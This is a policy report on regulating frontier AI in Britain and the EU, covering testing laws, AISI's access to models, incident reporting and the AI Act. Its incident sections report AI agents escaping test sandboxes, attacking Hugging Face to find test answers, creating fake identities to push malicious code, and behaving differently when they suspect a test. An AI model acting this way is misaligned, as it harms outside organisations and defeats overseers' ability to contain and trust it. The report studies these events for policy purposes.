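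The direct cost might still be small for the largest developers. If a testing law cost a company £20 million a year in staff, lawyers and secure facilities, about 83,000 subscribers paying £20 a month would bring in that much. That is roughly one person in 830 in the UK. The company would need more subscribers to cover the computing they use, but a popular chatbot should easily attract enough. A start-up with 5,000 British subscribers would take in only £1.2 million a year and might well leave. An exemption for small developers, like the one the Tony Blair Institute proposed in 2024, would remove most of that risk.

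Fines could worry a large company more than the cost of testing. The Cyber Bill allows penalties of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Britain has about 3% of the world economy. If a developer earned 3% of its revenue in Britain, one maximum fine under a frontier law with the same ceiling would exceed its annual British sales. Regulators rarely impose maximum fines, but a cautious board might consider the risk before launching a product the law did not clearly allow. Basing the maximum on British turnover would remove the problem, but it would also make the law a weaker deterrent for a company with few British sales.

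Developers may also object to a requirement because of the precedent it sets. Giving British testers access to a model's inner workings costs little in itself, but a company might still resist the rule for fear that 20 other governments, some of them much less trustworthy, would then ask for the same access.

The Business Committee hopes AI will bring economic growth, which gives ministers a reason to worry about losing access to new models. But most of that gain would go to the firms and workers who use AI. Developers would collect only what those users paid them, so the growth isn't a measure of how much they would lose by leaving the UK.

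A large developer seems unlikely to leave Britain over incident reports or a short test. OpenAI, for example, supports binding UK requirements. A developer is more likely to hold back one product, as Meta did with Llama 4 in Europe, especially if the law's meaning is unclear.

Ministers could gather more evidence than they have published by drafting a few clauses and asking each developer in writing which ones would stop it selling in the UK, and why. They could use confidential figures for British revenue and expected costs to check whether the answers were plausible. A company that called a clause unworkable after accepting the same duty elsewhere would need to explain the difference. Without such answers, Reynolds's warning is a reasonable worry that isn't tied to any named company.

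### AISI's early access

The officials' fear about AISI is easier to examine, because the institute did lose early access to new models in September 2026, though no British law caused the loss.

Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model's pre-release tests. In July, AISI had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities in a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not given a reason for its decision or linked it to those findings.

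A better explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. The official justified this by saying "because they're American companies", and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. The request also covered the models released on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

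On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan. The timing suggests that the American request, not a quarrel with Anthropic, had kept AISI out.

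The officials are right that early access can disappear within weeks, and a dispute over a new regulator might have made it harder to regain. But the American government's stated reason was the security of its own systems, and that reason would have applied whatever Parliament had done.

A British law in force that September could have made matters worse for customers if it had banned the sale of frontier models until AISI had tested them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had followed the White House's request, AISI's loss of access would have kept the models of 22 September off sale in Britain until at least 11 October, 19 days later, and AISI would then have needed time to test them. But the companies would have been losing British sales every day, which would have given them a strong reason to press the White House to change its mind. A law that gave AISI a right of access but let sales go ahead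 would have avoided the delay, but also removed that pressure.

An incident-reporting law looks much less likely to annoy the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A similar British law would require American companies to report information they already have to give their own government, though they might still object to sending it abroad.

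Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI tested it under a voluntary arrangement with the company. European bodies that wanted the model also depended on Anthropic's consent, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models were not yet enforceable. The episode therefore cannot show whether the EU's legal approach gives better or worse access than Britain's voluntary one. American export controls later led Anthropic to withdraw the Mythos models it had offered to selected customers, along with Fable, a version for general use. GovAI concluded that US national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europe than regulation.

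The better comparison is with the EU since August 2026, when its powers became enforceable. The officials' fear will look exaggerated if the EU starts to receive models before release and companies keep cooperating with it as fully as they do with AISI, but well founded if companies give the EU only what the law demands and speak more frankly to AISI. To judge this, Parliament would need to know when AISI received each model, how long it had before release, and whether its staff could examine the model's inner workings. AISI could give those records to a committee in confidence if the companies objected to publication.

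## Is voluntary testing enough, and could a UK law bind foreign developers?

Voluntary cooperation has given AISI access that ordinary customers don't get. Companies let its staff test models before release and with some safeguards switched off. But the companies decide when to hand over a model, and AISI cannot stop a release, whatever its tests find.

### What AISI sees, and when

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI had four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, to test a pre-release version's hacking ability. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, so customers could already use it when AISI published its results on 1 December.

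AISI can also keep studying a model long after the first tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why an Anthropic model had attacked real people during an AISI test in July. They rebuilt the test as a simulation, reran the model in it and analysed its reasoning. Their study came out in October, on the same day as Anthropic's account.

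AISI can evidently publish findings that embarrass a company, but no statute gives it the right to do so. Its agreements with developers determine what it may disclose. It also has reason to withhold some material, since a full description of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. A developer that disliked one report could refuse to supply its next model.

### The Zero Energy test

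The November test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers build for an attacker to break into. AISI spent five months on this one, called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike all of AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, far less than a company would pay a human expert for a day's work.

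The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public use. Alert staff at a real company might well notice the intruder. The safeguards are less reassuring, because they would not stop someone who had stolen the model or found a way round them.

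Even so, capability rose very quickly. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network only in April, according to AISI's blog post on the Zero Energy results (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. A law that named a particular test would probably have needed amending within the year.

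AISI's results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model. However, OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards were good enough for release. The episode also does not show what a company would do if AISI asked it to delay a release.

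### How companies have kept the Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The largest American developers did so, although xAI, Elon Musk's company, produced only a draft. It promised a final version by May 2025 and published one in August.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known alleged lapse. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no safety information for about three weeks, and the first document was short. It later confirmed that it gave AISI the model only after the public release. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

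Whether Google broke its commitments is debatable. Companies agreed to be open about their safety work and to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all". The commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's results and do not require government testing. A duty to publish the results before release would have settled the question.

Companies may also revise the thresholds they promised to set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and models that help people develop biological or chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise its thresholds as its understanding of the risks improves, but if it sets them itself, it can also change them when a model gets close.

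### Agents that left their tests

Several incidents in 2026 tested another part of voluntary cooperation, which is whether companies tell anyone when something goes wrong.

The largest incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a "sandbox" meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents began using Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, as a message board, and in early July they damaged it badly enough to cause an outage. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the same program to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, to look for the answers to their test. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents shared the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

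Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and published a full account on 26 August alongside an outside investigation. That was fairly quick once the company understood what had happened. But Jackson and Ford found that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement.

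Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. AISI's pre-release tests might not have included it, since the company might never have released it. OpenAI also found that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but the internal tests ran without those safeguards.

Anthropic checked its own records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In August, while collecting records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found a fourth case. It had happened in January, about eight months before the public learned of it on 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a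 wider search of roughly 481 million records, which found no other case as serious.

AISI had its own incident on 28 July, when its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

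AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the agents to stay off it, and had no monitoring that could stop a run in progress. It published a report on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more incidents the same day, including one in which a model broke into a real website. AISI (2026) later said its own incident had caused no real-world harm, and described extensive work to tighten its security.

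### Whether anyone had to report

No UK law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the British authorities that their agents had escaped. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer but does not require anyone to report a break-in. Data protection law might have required a report if the attack had exposed British users' personal details, but that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, which held the data, not on OpenAI, whose models broke in.

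Companies disclosed these incidents, which counts in favour of the voluntary approach. They also published far more detail than a short statutory notice would normally contain. However, Hugging Face had already made the attack on it public, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. The public also cannot know how many incidents companies found but did not disclose.

A reporting duty would have helped most before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had covered failed containment as well as harm to outsiders, the message board in May or the outage in July might have triggered a report. But a deadline such as 72 hours usually starts when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic did not know about its January case until August, so it could have reported then and still met the deadline. To catch such cases sooner, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their tests and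 keep usable records.

The same rules should apply to AISI. If a law gave it access to every frontier model, the institute would test more powerful systems, often with safeguards off. Developers could reasonably ask for proof that it can contain those systems.

### What METR learned from withheld material

The published parts of a company's safety report may give a better impression than the full report. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models and their risks, could compare the two when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gave it the internal version, which included material missing from the public one.

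Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk.

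Some of the withheld examples concerned the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch bad behaviour by its models. These examples led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their view of the overall risk in July, but it would matter more for a later, more capable model, because Anthropic would then rely more heavily on its monitoring.

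Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and METR said its conclusions had not changed during the company's checks. By November the terms were better. METR received extensive further data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact confidential details, but METR could tell readers if it had, and whether the missing details affected the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

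Parliament could use the November terms as a model for the independent verification that the Business Committee wants. They protect a company's secrets without letting it hide how important those secrets are. At present, a reviewer gets such terms only if the company offers them, and another developer could refuse.

### Models that suspect a test

Even compulsory testing would give a regulator an incomplete picture, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model acts more carefully when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

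A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not show how often its behaviour changed. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to that. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse.

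Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model more dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

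This weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra must have had the skill to break into Zero Energy, because it did so, whatever it believed about its surroundings. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model might hold back on purpose. Mandatory tests would therefore be better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A regulator would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and access to its inner workings.

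### Attaching a law to sale or use in Britain

Parliament can make rules for foreign companies, although British courts assume that an act does not apply abroad unless it says so. The Business Committee describes most leading developers as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which overstates the limits on Parliament's power to make rules, but enforcing those rules against foreign companies is difficult in practice.

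British laws usually reach foreign companies by tying the duty to something that happens in the UK. Data protection law covers a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour there. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign website if, for instance, it has a significant number of British users. A frontier law could similarly apply to any developer whose model is on sale in Britain, either directly or inside another firm's product. If it covered only direct sales, it might miss the developer behind the supermarket's CV scanner, whose only customer could be a software firm in Ireland.

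The duty could still cover events abroad. As a condition of selling in the UK, a developer might have to show how it contains its agents during tests in California. A British regulator could reject the evidence and refuse permission to sell, but it could not send inspectors into the developer's Californian office unless the developer or the American authorities agreed.

Fines are the most obvious way to enforce such a law, but they depend on the company having money or property that UK courts can seize, because foreign courts generally do not collect another country's regulatory penalties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to ignore a fine because they all have London offices and British customers, but a Chinese developer with neither could leave it unpaid.

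Parliament could also let a court restrict a service. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop working with a website, or internet providers to block it. The same orders could cut off a chatbot, though some people would get round a block. A court would hesitate to use them against a model that thousands of British firms had built into their products, because the order would cause the loss of access that ministers fear.

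Using public purchasing would require much less new law. The government could refuse to buy any system whose underlying model AISI had not tested. This would give any company that wants to sell to the NHS or the Ministry of Defence a reason to cooperate, but it would not affect a developer that sells only to consumers.

The last option is to place duties on deployers, which avoids enforcement abroad. A financial regulator could tell British banks not to use an untested model, and the developer would have to get it tested or lose the banks as customers. But this puts the work on organisations that cannot examine the model themselves, which is the Human Rights Committee's objection to the present system. A bank could probably manage the work, but a care home would need a public list of approved models.

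### What happened with Clearview AI and 4chan

The case of Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs for its face-matching service, shows how far a British law can apply and how slowly a regulator may get a result. In May 2022 the data protection regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The company had no office in the UK and by then no British customers. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 because it thought the case fell outside the law, as Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies.

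The regulator appealed, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the law did apply because Clearview's work was connected with monitoring people in Britain, even though its customers abroad did the monitoring. The judges sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, so Clearview had still not had to pay after more than three years of litigation.

A frontier law tied to British sales would avoid much of this argument, because a company that charges British subscribers can hardly deny its connection with the country. Clear wording in the act would help too. But a developer could still appeal against each decision, and if an appeal took three years, GPT-6.2 Astra might be obsolete before a court ruled on whether AISI should have tested it. A regulator would therefore need interim powers that apply during an appeal.

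Ofcom has had mixed results enforcing the Online Safety Act against foreign websites. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, said through its lawyer that it would not pay. Several file-sharing services blocked British visitors while Ofcom was investigating them. The company that owns Pornhub introduced age checks in July 2025. In February 2026 it blocked British users who had not already proved their age.

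The large AI developers have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does. They employ people here, sell to big companies and want government contracts, so most would probably obey the law, or challenge it in court if they found it unacceptable. A small foreign developer with no British staff or income is more likely to defy the law openly. Blocking its service may be the only direct sanction, and this would work better against a business product than against a free website.

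### Open-weight models

Most of these methods depend on the developer still controlling the model. A British user can download an open-weight model once and run it on their own computer, without an account, a payment or further contact with the developer. A court could order websites to stop offering the model, but existing copies would remain and other sites could host new ones. Fining the developer might not make anyone safer either, because people could still use those copies.

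Suppose a Chinese company with no British business releases an open-weight model that turns out to be very good at hacking. A London hospital downloads it to summarise patients' notes, and a criminal in Leeds downloads it to attack the hospital. A regulator could order the hospital to stop using the model or add safeguards, because the hospital is subject to UK law and has a reputation to protect. If the hospital rented computing power to run the model, the regulator could also place duties on the cloud company. The criminal would ignore such orders, and the police could act only after identifying him.

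AISI could still download the model and test it without anyone's permission, so access is easier than with a closed model. But the tests would come after release, too late to keep the model from the criminal, though the results could still help the hospital defend itself. The Business Committee's stronger safeguards before release would work only on developers with something to lose in Britain. Google and Meta, which have both released open-weight models, have large businesses here, but the Chinese company in this example has none.

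## What EU law requires of AI model providers

Chapter V of the AI Act sets the rules for general-purpose models. They apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, even as a free download. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

Providers have to document their models and share some information about them, but they do not need permission to release them. Providers of the most capable models also have to look for and reduce systemic risks. Under the definition that accompanies *Article 55* of the AI Act, a risk is systemic if it comes from the capabilities of these models and could do widespread harm through the products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples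 such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

### Duties of every provider

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model has four main duties, which the Commission's *Article 53* sets out in full.

The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and keep it up to date. The AI Office and national regulators can ask to see it, but the public has no right to it.

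The provider also has to give information about the model to companies that want to build on it. If the supermarket's CV scanner were on sale in the EU, the software firm behind it would be entitled to documents on what the language model can and cannot do well. In them, the provider might warn, for example, that the model summarises CVs less reliably in Polish than in English. The provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the firm may not learn everything it wants to know.

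Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers refuse to have their work copied for data mining. For example, a newspaper can put an instruction on its website that automated programs should not copy its articles, and the provider needs technology that recognises such instructions.

Finally, the provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary describes the main sources but does not list every work, so a novelist might be unable to tell whether her book was used. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that some providers have not published a summary and that the Commission has asked them for more transparency.

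A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. The AI Office can then contact the provider through that representative.

Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers of a new one. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they do if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. The software firm would use far less than that to train an existing language model on a few thousand CVs.

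### The exemption for open models

Providers of open models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it. They must also publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A company that publishes the parameters but allows only research use does not qualify.

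The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. That makes sense, because outsiders cannot tell from an open model's parameters which books or websites the provider copied.

The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk, so its provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. Because the provider of an open model cannot recall copies, it has to do most of its work on reducing risk before release. The Chinese company in the earlier example would have to assess its model's hacking ability and deal with the danger before offering the model in the EU. The law is clear about that, but the EU would have the same difficulty as Britain in enforcing it against a company with no European business.

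### Working out the compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the figure ControlAI later chose for its training licence. Engineers can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

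Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with about 111 billion parameters would reach the threshold if trained on the same text. Training one with 8 billion would take about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for the model to count as general-purpose but far too little for the presumption to apply.

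Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the total has to include later training that improves the model and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

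### One provider, from notification to a fine

An American company that trained the 400-billion-parameter model over 90 days at a steady pace would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 25. According to PPC Land, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of knowing that it will. A company that has already reserved the computing power knows before training starts that it will reach the threshold, so it cannot wait until day 39, two weeks after passing it. The notification has to include the estimated computation and how the company estimated it.

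If the model turned out much weaker than the leading ones, the company could present its test results and ask the Commission not to classify it as a systemic-risk model. Otherwise, according to Taylor Wessing, the Commission adds the model to a public list that it keeps up to date.

The company then has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous. If they find the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the company must reduce that risk, perhaps by removing some material from the training data or by blocking certain requests. It also has to protect the model, and the computers and buildings that house it, against theft and attack.

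Six months after the launch, thieves copy the model's parameters from the company's servers. The company doesn't report the theft for three months because it is negotiating with investors. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents, and possible ways to fix them, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a first offence would probably be much lower than the maximum.

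### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 does not specify how many days "without undue delay" allows, or how thorough an evaluation must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, provides much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

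Signing is voluntary. The news site Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

Meta still has the same legal duties as Google, but Google can use its compliance with the code to show that it meets them, while Meta has to explain its own methods and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Signing does not protect a company from investigation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that following one does not create a presumption that the company complies with the law, which only an official European technical standard can do.

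Under the safety chapter, a company should write a framework for managing systemic risk within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The company has to say in advance what level of risk it would accept, and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. For each model it then writes a report on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on sale.

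Companies also promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They agree not to retaliate against staff who report concerns to the AI Office.

The code sets deadlines for a company's first report of an incident. The company has two days from learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft in the example, and ten for a death. A signatory that waited three months would find it very hard to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

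Like the Seoul commitments, the code lets each company set its own limits on acceptable risk. But under the code, the company must justify those limits to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge them if they look too loose. Whether this leads to stricter limits depends on how much the AI Office knows about the models and how willing it is to argue with the companies.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

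For the first year, the Commission could only encourage providers to comply. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model for that evaluation, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that obstructs an evaluation or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

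*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the EU's power to evaluate models as applying before release. That is not certain, because it depends on how far the Act's research exemption goes.

Models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply. The AI Office will not supervise them until August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

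Staffing is a more immediate limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but does not have enough political backing, money or expertise to use them quickly.

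People also disagree about what these staff should work on, because there are so few of them that time spent on one risk leaves less for others. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources "solely" on cyberattacks and loss of control. She is concerned that discrimination and privacy would then get little attention, although the Commission lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

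### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns escaped agents that hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October 2026 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

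Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has therefore not opened a formal case or found that either company broke the law.

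According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. This possible breach is simpler than the others because the Commission could pursue it without first deciding whether OpenAI's containment was good enough.

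The duties to assess risks and report incidents already applied in May and July, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that it cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission might reply that a company that had still not filed a required report in August was still in breach after the power to fine began. That argument would be harder to make about an attack that ended in July.

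Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies. Bloomberg's report of planned proceedings concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act did not apply to the tests. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act altogether. Constantin reports that some lawyers think these exclusions put the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

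Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model still in testing. The exemption is also sensible, because a university that had to meet every duty before trying out an idea might not bother, and safety researchers need to test dangerous behaviour to prevent it.

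The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that providers of advanced models must deal with systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large training run. The notification rule supports this reading, because a company may have to notify the Commission before the model exists, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. Article 55 also mentions risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

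According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market even if no customer has bought it, when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. An unreleased model that writes a company's software in its Paris office might therefore be covered, while the same model used in California might not be, because the Act defines putting a system into service by its use in the EU. OpenAI's research model is a difficult case for the Commission because most of its activity took place in OpenAI's own tests.

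The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but the companies meant to run closed tests, and the Act's definition of real-world testing describes something planned. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the exemption applies.

The exemption covers only work before release, so it would be much weaker if the model in a test was already on sale. The Commission might also avoid the question of whether the exemption applies by examining how a company manages risk across all its models, including those on sale. If the same staff and containment methods protect both its tests and its products, a failed test could cast doubt on the safeguards for those products. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

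Even if the Commission won, a recall would achieve little for a model that nobody outside the company has. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He wants regulators to spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Cutting access would do more to prevent another attack than banning sales of the model.

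### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The July amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties on high-risk AI systems but did not delay the separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties had been due to start applying on 2 August 2026.

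The rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The reason given in the amending law is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A CV scanner is in the first group. If the supermarket used it in an Irish branch, the provider of the underlying language model would already have duties that the Commission could enforce, but the main duties on the scanner itself would not apply for another year.

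Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also received four more months to start marking the output as artificial in a way that software can detect, if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

The amendments left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but affected model providers in smaller ways. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which would have given the code more weight, and it must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in their models, but only under strict conditions and where other data would not be enough.

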